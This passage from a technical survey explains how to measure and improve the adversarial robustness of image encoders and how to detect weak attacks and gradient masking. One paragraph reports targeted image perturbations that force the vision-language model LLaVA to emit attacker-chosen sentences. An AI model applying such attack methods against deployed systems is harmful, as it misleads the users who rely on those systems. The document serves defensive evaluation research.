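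Part of the explanation may be that AUROC depends only on how the classifier ranks images. If darkening moved every embedding by the same vector and the classifier were linear, every image's score for a given disease would change by the same amount, so the ranking would stay the same however far the embeddings moved. Brightening may also destroy more information, because if the program clips pixel values, all those pushed past the maximum become the same.

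These results need some caution because AUROC on clean images was only 0.58 to 0.65, which left little room for it to fall, and the main test used 1,000 images. Mansur and colleagues did not divide the embedding shift by a typical distance between clean images, so it is hard to say how large a shift a cosine similarity of 0.39 represents for these encoders. One of the black-box attacks estimated a damaging direction by random probing. With a budget of 0.20, or 51 grey levels, it caused no measurable loss of AUROC in the three medical encoders, so the search was probably weak.

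Mansur and colleagues then retrained the small network and the classifier on clean and perturbed images, with a penalty on the cosine distance between the two versions. This raised the similarity above 0.97 in nearly every case. Average AUROC under the five tests rose from 0.58 to 0.68 for I-JEPA, but only from 0.60 to 0.62 for RadJEPA, the third medical encoder. On brightened images, RadJEPA scored 0.53 before and after retraining. I-JEPA's 0.68 is higher than its original score on clean images, so some of its gain probably came from the extra training rather than greater stability.

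They also tried a codebook, which matches each local embedding to the nearest of 128 stored vectors. This should cancel any shift too small to change the nearest vector. They trained the codebook only on clean images, and its average AUROC for I-JEPA fell from 0.70 on clean images to 0.55 on perturbed ones. They also passed the unmatched features to the classifier, which may have let some of the perturbation through.

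### Training encoders to keep embeddings close

The best evidence for embedding distance as a measure of robustness comes from using it as a training goal. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, introduced FARE, which fine-tunes CLIP's image encoder without labels. Its loss for an image x is

max over δ of ‖h(x + δ) − h₀(x)‖²

where h is the encoder in training, h₀ is the original CLIP encoder, and δ ranges over the perturbation budget. Ten steps of PGD approximate the maximum.

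Using the original encoder as the reference avoids the constant-encoder problem. A constant encoder would have a large loss because CLIP gives different images different embeddings. If the loss for an image is L, the new encoder's embeddings of the clean and attacked images both lie within √L of the original embedding, because the budget includes δ = 0. The embedding shift is therefore at most 2√L. Reducing the loss makes the encoder more stable and keeps it faithful to CLIP.

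Schlarmann and colleagues proved that this fidelity protects classifiers built from text. If two image embeddings are u and v, the cosine similarity of each with any phrase differs by at most

2‖u − v‖ / (the longer of ‖u‖ and ‖v‖)

The inequality was applied to clean embeddings from the old and new encoders, but it also holds for clean and attacked embeddings from one encoder. If the clean embedding has length 10 and an attack moves it by 0.5 without making it longer, each class score changes by at most 0.1. A class that leads by more than 0.2 therefore keeps its lead.

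They fine-tuned a large CLIP encoder for two passes through ImageNet, using about 0.2% of the computation of CLIP's original training. They compared it with TeCoA, an earlier method that trains adversarially with ImageNet labels. The table shows average accuracy on 13 other datasets. The evaluation used text phrases as the head and attacked the labels with two strong variants of PGD.

| Encoder | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 |
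|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |

Training on an embedding distance thus made the model substantially more robust to label attacks on datasets not used in fine-tuning. It also lowered clean accuracy by 6 to 12 points. On ImageNet, whose labels TeCoA used in training, TeCoA kept 44.3% accuracy at 4/255 and FARE kept 33.3%.

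PCAM, one of the 13 datasets, contains tissue images in two classes and shows the constant-encoder problem in practice. The FARE encoder trained at 4/255 scored 50.0% on its clean images and 50.2% at both attack budgets. This is chance level, and it is what a classifier would score if it gave nearly every image the same label. The result still raises the robust average. Without PCAM, the averages at 4/255 are 31.0% for FARE and 30.9% for TeCoA, so almost all of FARE's small lead at that budget comes from PCAM.

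FARE also protected systems that contain the encoder. Schlarmann and colleagues replaced the image encoder in LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, without retraining the rest. They then ran 10,000-step attacks at 4/255 to make LLaVA produce an exact sentence of the attacker's choice. All 150 attacks succeeded with the original encoder, and none succeeded with the FARE encoder trained at 4/255. That encoder protected LLaVA less well against attacks meant only to make its captions worse. These attacks lowered its captioning score on MS-COCO photographs from 102.4 to 40.9, compared with a fall from 115.5 to 3.1 with the original encoder.

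### Limiting how far the clean embedding drifts

FARE's single loss does not control how much it sacrifices fidelity for stability. Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues (2025), in *LORE*, found that clean accuracy dropped sharply early in FARE training, especially at large budgets. Their method, LORE, uses the same adversarial loss but adds a limit on how far each clean embedding may drift from the original:

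‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖² ≤ ρ ‖h₀(x)‖²

A second, small network learns how heavily to penalise violations for each image. The limit also caps the change in cosine similarity with any phrase at 2√ρ. This guarantee is loose, allowing a change of 0.63 at ρ = 0.1, but the constraint helped in practice. With a smaller CLIP encoder trained at 4/255, average accuracy on the 13 datasets rose from FARE's 44.7% to 50.2% on clean images and from 18.2% to 22.5% under attack at 4/255.

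Khodabandeh and colleagues also fine-tuned a small DINOv2 encoder and tested it on ImageNet with a fixed head:

| Method and training budget | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FARE, 4/255 | 69.2% | 30.7% | 2.9% |
| LORE, 4/255 | 77.3% | 30.3% | 5.8% |
| FARE, 8/255 | 55.1% | 30.0% | 8.1% |
| LORE, 8/255 | 75.1% | 36.8% | 13.7% |

LORE always kept more clean accuracy, though it did not do better in every comparison. In the experiments with CLIP, a larger ρ increased robustness but reduced clean accuracy. Choosing ρ therefore requires measuring both how far an attack moves an embedding and how far training has moved it from a useful starting point.

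Despite these gains, an encoder with small shifts may still fail under label attacks, since even a small shift can exceed the safe radius. FARE and LORE count as evidence because Schlarmann, Khodabandeh and their colleagues also tested the finished encoders with label attacks.

### Do rankings hold across tasks?

The robustness ranking of encoders can change with the measure. Petrov and Kwiatkowska found that, of seven encoders, AMDIM had the lowest overlap risk and the highest breakaway risk. Çağatan and colleagues tested whether rankings also change with the task, which matters to anyone choosing one encoder for several tasks. They trained a new head for each task and left the encoder unchanged. The table shows the percentage of its clean score that each encoder lost, averaged over many attacks.

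| Encoder | ImageNet | Other classification datasets | Segmentation | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v3 | 46% | 51% | 74% | 79% |
| BYOL | 48% | 55% | 75% | 80% |
| VICReg | 48% | 54% | 74% | 84% |
| Barlow Twins | 49% | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| SimCLR | 53% | 57% | 74% | 85% |
| DINO | 55% | 57% | 76% | 75% |
| Trained with labels | 55% | 60% | 78% | 79% |
| SwAV | 57% | 60% | 75% | 76% |

The ranking carried over well to other classification datasets. The rank correlation with ImageNet, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.93 over all attacks and 0.79 for attacks that compute a separate perturbation for each image. Fine-tuning the whole network lowered the correlation to 0.12 for these per-image attacks, but the correlation was still 0.88 for universal perturbations, which add the same pattern to every image.

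The encoders' ranking on ImageNet carried over poorly to other kinds of task. VICReg was among the best encoders on ImageNet and nearly the worst at detecting people, while SwAV was the worst on ImageNet and third best at detection. In the published averages, the rank correlation with ImageNet is about 0.5 for segmentation and −0.3 for detection. With only eight encoders, neither correlation is clearly different from zero. The segmentation losses also differ by only five points, so small errors could change the ranking.

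The ranking on ImageNet mostly reflects resistance to very small perturbations and weak attacks, such as one that changes a single pixel and left accuracy between 66% and 73%. Çağatan and colleagues list L∞ budgets of 0.25 and 1 for FGSM and PGD on ImageNet, without a unit. The budgets are presumably in grey levels, because the encoders kept 26% to 42% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD at 0.25, which would be implausible on the 0-to-1 scale. Rounding the image to whole grey levels removes a change of a quarter of a level. At a budget of 1, the same PGD attack left every encoder with at most 1.5% accuracy.

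The attacks also differed between tasks, so a change in ranking may come from the attack rather than the task. For detection, encoders scored between 75 and 83 out of 100 under PGD, but most scored below 5 under several other attacks. An average over such different attacks is a poor guide to the worst case.

Kowalczuk and colleagues also found evidence that robustness does not carry over between tasks. Adversarial fine-tuning methods that earlier researchers had tested only on classification significantly worsened both clean and robust performance on other tasks. An encoder intended for segmentation or depth estimation therefore needs to be tested with attacks on that task, even if its embedding shift is small and it still classifies accurately under attack.

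## Checking the attack and reporting the result

An attack can fail because the network is robust or because the attack is weak, and the results may look the same in both cases. An attack gives only a lower bound on the worst embedding shift and an upper bound on robust accuracy, so a weak attack makes the network look more robust on both measures. If the network still classifies 60% of images correctly under attack, its robust accuracy is at most 60% and may be zero.

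Running several attacks and keeping the worst result for each image tightens the bounds on both robust accuracy and embedding shift. Suppose a classifier labels ten images correctly before any attack. One attack causes errors on images 1, 2 and 3, and another causes errors on images 3, 4 and 5. Each attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 70%, but together they cause errors on five images, so the true figure is at most 50%. For embeddings, the worst result is the largest shift that any attack found for each image.

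### Gradient masking

Gradient attacks often fail on vulnerable models because of gradient masking, in which the model's gradients do not lead the attack to the adversarial examples that exist. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) studied nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, and found that seven relied on gradient masking. They broke six of these completely and the seventh partially, under the conditions set in each defence's own paper.

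Thermometer encoding, one of the seven defences, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change in the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so the attack has no useful gradient to follow. Athalye and colleagues ran the network normally but computed the gradient as if the encoding were a smooth ramp. At a budget of 0.031 on CIFAR-10, this cut the accuracy of an adversarially trained version from 80% to 30%. A network adversarially trained without the encoding kept 47% accuracy, so the encoding had made the network weaker.

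Randomness can also mask gradients. Another defence randomly switched off activations, and its designers had tested it with a single gradient step. An attack that averaged the gradient over ten random draws at each step reduced the defence's accuracy to 0%.

Gradient masking can also come from the scale of the class scores. Suppose the correct class scores 2 and the only other class scores 1. Multiplying the head's weights and constants by 200 changes no predicted labels, but the scores become 400 and 200, and the wrong class's probability falls to about 10⁻⁸⁷. Single-precision arithmetic rounds this to zero, so the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is exactly zero and PGD's steps do not change the image.

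Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 network. An improved version of PGD using cross-entropy lowered the network's accuracy only from 81.3% to 79.7%, while their full set of attacks lowered it to 40.2%. Dividing the network's scores by a constant was enough to make PGD much more effective.

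An embedding attack avoids this last problem because it does not use the class scores. It can still be affected by masking inside the encoder or in an earlier step such as thermometer encoding.

### Checks for a weak attack

The simplest check is to increase the number of steps and restarts until the result stops changing. This is necessary but not sufficient. Croce and Hein ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 steps at seven fixed step sizes, and the loss tended to level off below the value their improved version reached, so the researcher should also vary the step size.

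Athalye and colleagues list further warning signs, which give four more checks:

- **Iterative attacks should beat one-step attacks.** If FGSM does more damage than PGD at the same budget, PGD has probably become stuck.
- **Larger budgets should do more damage.** Every perturbation allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so the worst case cannot improve.
- **An attack with no budget should succeed on every image.** It could turn any picture solid grey.
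- **Attacks that do not use the model's gradients should not win.** These include random search, attacks that only query the model, and perturbations transferred from another network.

The thermometer encoding paper's results failed the last check. Perturbations computed on a different network reduced accuracy to 67%, while the paper's white-box attack reduced it only to 80%.

Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, ran most of these checks on 25 CIFAR-10 networks. The table shows the percentage of images that six of these networks classified correctly. SPSA estimates the attack direction using only the model's outputs, and AutoAttack is Croce and Hein's full set of attacks. The last two rows are published defences.

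| Network | FGSM, 8/255 | PGD, 8/255 | PGD, 16/255 | PGD, no limit | SPSA, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended ResNet-18 | 43.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Trained on PGD at 8/255 | 35.0 | 29.5 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 39.0 | 27.5 |
| Trained on FGSM at 16/255 | 77.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Trained with gradient clipping | 54.0 | 11.5 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 41.0 | 0.0 |
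| Feature Scatter | 71.5 | 67.5 | 61.5 | 0.0 | 67.0 | 39.0 |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 76.0 | 73.5 | 70.0 | 4.0 | 73.0 | 39.0 |

Adversarial Interpolation fails the checks. Doubling the perturbation budget lowered its accuracy under PGD by only 3.5 percentage points, and PGD with no limit on the perturbation still failed on 4% of images. The network trained on FGSM fails the budget check under FGSM, since its accuracy rose from 77.0% to 88.5% when the budget doubled.

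Feature Scatter is more worrying. PGD beat FGSM, SPSA did no better than PGD beyond sampling error, and PGD with no perturbation limit caused a misclassification every time. The only clear warning was that doubling the budget lowered accuracy little further. Yet AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 39.0%, 28.5 points lower than PGD did.

Passing the checks therefore does not prove that an attack is strong. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) criticise researchers for treating Athalye and colleagues' signs as a conclusive test, particularly for defences that add random noise to the network. Athalye and colleagues had warned that the signs might miss some cases.

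With small changes, the same checks work for embedding attacks. Without a budget, a targeted attack should reach the target's embedding exactly, because it could reproduce the target image. An untargeted attack should move the embedding at least as far as that of the most distant clean image, because it could reproduce that image. The budget check revealed that the targeted attacks in Petrov and Kwiatkowska's benchmark were weak.

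### Comparing the FGSM and PGD directions

Gomes also tested for masking with the average cosine similarity between FGSM and PGD perturbations, which Zhao and Bagchi used to compare the two attacks. A value near 1 means the gradient at the clean image points in roughly the same direction as PGD's final perturbation. In the earlier two-pixel example, FGSM gave (8, 8) and PGD ended at (8, −8), so the cosine is zero.

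With ten PGD steps of ε/4 at a budget of 8/255, the cosine was 0.72 for the network trained on PGD and 0.07 for the one trained on FGSM at 16/255. It was 0.12 for gradient clipping, 0.45 for Adversarial Interpolation, 0.48 for Feature Scatter, and between 0.65 and 0.77 for the other nine published defences.

However, the undefended ResNet-18 scored only 0.06. A low cosine means that the first gradient is a poor guide to the worst perturbation, but this is also true of ordinary networks that PGD fools easily. The test is therefore informative mainly when a network appears robust, and Gomes recommends comparing that network with a robust one of the same architecture. The test takes much less compute than AutoAttack, so it is useful as an early warning.

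An untargeted embedding attack needs a different version of the test because its gradient at the clean image is zero. The researcher can compare the first step from a random start with the total movement by the end of the same run. Comparing separate runs would be misleading because, in a linear encoder, δ and −δ produce shifts of equal size, so the perturbations from two equally successful runs can have a cosine of −1.

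### AutoAttack

Before 2020, researchers mostly used PGD to compare defences, but each team chose its own step size, number of steps and loss. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to remove those choices. It has four parts:

| Part | Method | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | PGD with an automatic step size | 100 steps |
| APGD, targeted DLR | The same, aimed at chosen wrong classes with a different loss | 100 steps for each of 9 classes |
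| Targeted FAB | Looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label | 100 steps for each of 9 classes |
| Square Attack | Random search that uses only the class scores | 5,000 queries |

An image counts as robust only if all four parts fail on it.

APGD starts with a step size of 2ε and checks its progress at set points, which in a 100-step run come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70 and so on. At each check, it halves the step size and returns to the best perturbation found so far if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving at the current step size. The attack therefore searches broadly at first, then gradually focuses on the most promising area.

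The difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss addresses the problem of scale. For an untargeted attack it is

DLR = −(z_y − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

where z_y is the score of the correct class. With scores of 5, 3 and 1, and the first class correct, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying every score by 200 leaves it at −0.5, so the gradient does not vanish. The targeted version replaces the highest other score with that of the chosen class and slightly changes the denominator.

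The choice of loss mattered more than the automatic step size. Across 43 networks trained to resist L∞ attacks, average accuracy with cross-entropy loss was 54.8% under the best version of PGD with a fixed step size and 54.0% under APGD, which sets its step size automatically. Changing APGD's loss to DLR lowered the average to 48.5%. In one extreme case, a network had 89.5% accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy and 0% under targeted DLR.

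Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack on 49 published models that don't use randomness. For 48 of them, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and more than 30 in eight. For the remaining model, the two figures differed by only 0.03 points, and its designers had used 180 restarts of 200 steps each. The robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network fell only from 47.0% to 44.0%, which supports adversarial training as a real defence. These results explain why AutoAttack replaced plain PGD for standard comparisons of accuracy.

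### RobustBench in 2026

*RobustBench* ranks models by the lowest robust accuracy found for each, whether with AutoAttack or with an attack designed for that model. The top entry for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is a network by Bartoldson and colleagues, with 73.71% robust and 93.68% clean accuracy. For ImageNet at 4/255, the top entry is MIMIR, a large transformer with 59.68% robust and 78.62% clean accuracy.

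*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counted 98 CIFAR-10 models and 30 ImageNet models on these two leaderboards in July 2026, and the newest dated from 2024. Its top scores, 75.28% on CIFAR-10 and 62.12% on ImageNet, are higher than these records because they come from AutoAttack alone. Both scores belong to MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in a trained network's activations. Stronger attacks lowered them to 73.10% and 58.92%.

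Other entries show larger gaps. A network built around a differential equation had 71.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, but its accuracy fell to 64.20% under perturbations transferred from the model it was based on. To limit such problems, *RobustBench* excludes models that have generally zero gradients, make randomised predictions, or contain an optimisation loop.

A robust model's clean accuracy should also be compared with that of an ordinary model. On average, the robust CIFAR-10 models were 7.6 percentage points less accurate on clean images than ordinary models of the same or similar architecture, and the robust ImageNet models were 8.5 points less accurate. More than half of the CIFAR-10 comparisons used a similar architecture rather than the same one, but the gap was about the same, at 7.9 points, when the architectures matched exactly. Bunzel recommends reporting this gap alongside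 robust accuracy.

### Convergence of an embedding attack

AutoAttack is designed to change labels, so it does not measure the largest embedding shift. One of its attacks, FAB, stops near the decision boundary, where the embedding may have moved very little. AutoAttack also skips its remaining attacks on an image once one has caused a misclassification. Its perturbations are still a useful check, because if any of them moves an image's embedding farther than the embedding attack did at the same budget, the embedding attack has not found the maximum.

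The main convergence check is to plot the shift against the number of steps. Suppose the median normalised shift on an encoder is:

| Steps | Restarts | Median normalised shift |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.55 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.63 |

A researcher who stopped at 20 steps would report a shift of 0.55, although the attack can reach at least 0.63. If another encoder had a converged shift of 0.60, the researcher would wrongly rank it as the one that shifts more. A sensible rule is to keep doubling the steps until the shift changes by much less than the differences the researcher wants to report. The upper quantiles need the same check, because the attack may take longer to converge on the most vulnerable images.

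The number of restarts needs checking too. If one start in five leads to the largest shift, a single run finds it 20% of the time, five runs 67% and twenty runs 99%. APGD can reduce the need to tune the step size, since its rules for adjusting it work for any objective with a gradient, including the distance between embeddings.

When testing several budgets, the researcher can start one of the runs at each larger budget from the best perturbation found at the previous one, so that the best shift found cannot fall as ε grows. The researcher should also keep the independent runs, because a smaller shift at a larger budget in those runs is a sign of a weak attack.

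### Sampling error and cost

Even a perfect attack gives an uncertain result if it covers only a sample of images. For a robust accuracy p measured on n random images, the 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n)

At 50% accuracy, the 95% margin of error from sampling is about ±14 points for 50 images, ±3.1 for 1,000 and ±1.0 for 10,000. Halving the error requires four times as many images. A demonstration in the *RobustBench* documentation runs two parts of AutoAttack on 50 CIFAR-10 images and gives a robust accuracy of 52%. The same model scores 59.53% under the full attack on the whole test set. A stronger attack cannot raise accuracy on the same images, so the difference must come from the sample.

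Leaderboard positions can also be uncertain. The ImageNet evaluation command in the documentation uses 5,000 images, which gives the top model a margin of error of about ±1.4 points. The top five models are within 1.2 points of each other.

Testing two models on the same images makes the comparison more precise. Suppose that out of 1,000 images, only model A gets 60 right and only model B gets 30 right. Their accuracy differs by 3 percentage points, with a margin of error of about ±1.9. If each model had been tested on a separate sample, the margin would be about ±4.4, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

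For a mean shift, the margin is 1.96 times the standard deviation divided by √n. If normalised shifts have a standard deviation of 0.2, 1,000 images give a margin of about ±0.012. For medians and quantiles, the researcher can use a bootstrap, which draws new samples of the same size from the tested images, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the result for each sample. The researcher should also recalculate the typical distance D each time. The bootstrap should resample images rather than pairs, because pairs that share an image are not independent.

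These margins do not cover differences between training runs or between random starts of the attack. They also give little information about a method's rare failures. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that its masking detector caught 11 of 12 known cases, or 92%, but gives a 95% interval of 64% to 100%.

PGD computes one gradient per image for each step of each restart. For 1,000 images, 20 steps and 5 restarts, this is 100,000 gradients, compared with 1,000 for FGSM. Repeating the PGD test at five perturbation budgets takes 500,000. In AutoAttack, the two APGD parts alone compute 1,000 gradients for an image on which every attack fails.

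With limited computing time, it is usually better to run the attack to convergence before adding images. More images reduce the sampling error but not the bias from a weak attack, so attacking 10,000 images with too few steps gives a precise but biased estimate.

### A report template

Athalye and colleagues ask for claims specific enough to test, including the perturbation budget and what the attacker knows. A report of an embedding measurement also needs to state the layer, distance and scale, because the result depends on them. The template below is filled in for Steinberg and Munro's study, which followed embedding shifts through a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

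| Line | Why the reader needs it | Steinberg and Munro |
|---|---|---|
| Norm and ε | A shift means little without the size of the change that caused it | L∞, 3/255 for FGSM and the basic iterative method; Carlini and Wagner's attack minimises L2 with no fixed budget |
| Attack objective | A label attack can miss the largest shift | Untargeted label attacks; **no embedding attack** |
| Steps, step size and restarts | A weak attack makes the model look stable | FGSM: 1 step; basic iterative method: 10 steps of 1/255; Carlini and Wagner: up to 1,000 steps in each of 5 searches; **no restarts or convergence check reported** |
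| Layer | Shifts differ between layers | Ten checkpoints, including the 512-entry pooled embedding |
| Distance | Euclidean and cosine distance can rank shifts differently | Both |
| Scale | Raw distances have no natural unit | Mean distance over 42,934,011 clean pairs, separately for each layer and distance |
| Noise baseline | The encoder may be sensitive to any disturbance | **Missing** |
| Neighbour measure | The same shift matters more in a crowded region | **Missing** |
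| Clean and robust accuracy | A stable embedding can be useless, and a small shift can still change the label | 92.67% clean; 15.57%, 0.27% and 0% under the three attacks |
| Curves over ε | A single budget can hide a change in ranking | **Missing** |
| Images counted | Selecting images can change the average | Successful attacks only: 7,710, 9,240 and 9,267 images |

The robust accuracies in the table are shares of all 10,000 test images. Steinberg and Munro instead count only the 9,267 images that the network originally classified correctly, which gives 16.80% for FGSM and 0.29% for the basic iterative method. Both choices are reasonable, but comparing 16.80% with another paper's accuracy on the full test set would make the network look slightly more robust than it is.

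The choice of images and attacks can also affect comparisons with a leaderboard. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used a quarter of the CIFAR test images and left out the FAB attack. Its accuracies were about 0.5 points higher than those on *RobustBench*, a difference close to the 0.61-point gap between the top two CIFAR-10 models.

Besides lacking a noise baseline, as already noted, Steinberg and Munro's study has no embedding attack, so it does not show how far the embeddings could move at 3/255. Steinberg and Munro published their code, so other researchers could add both.
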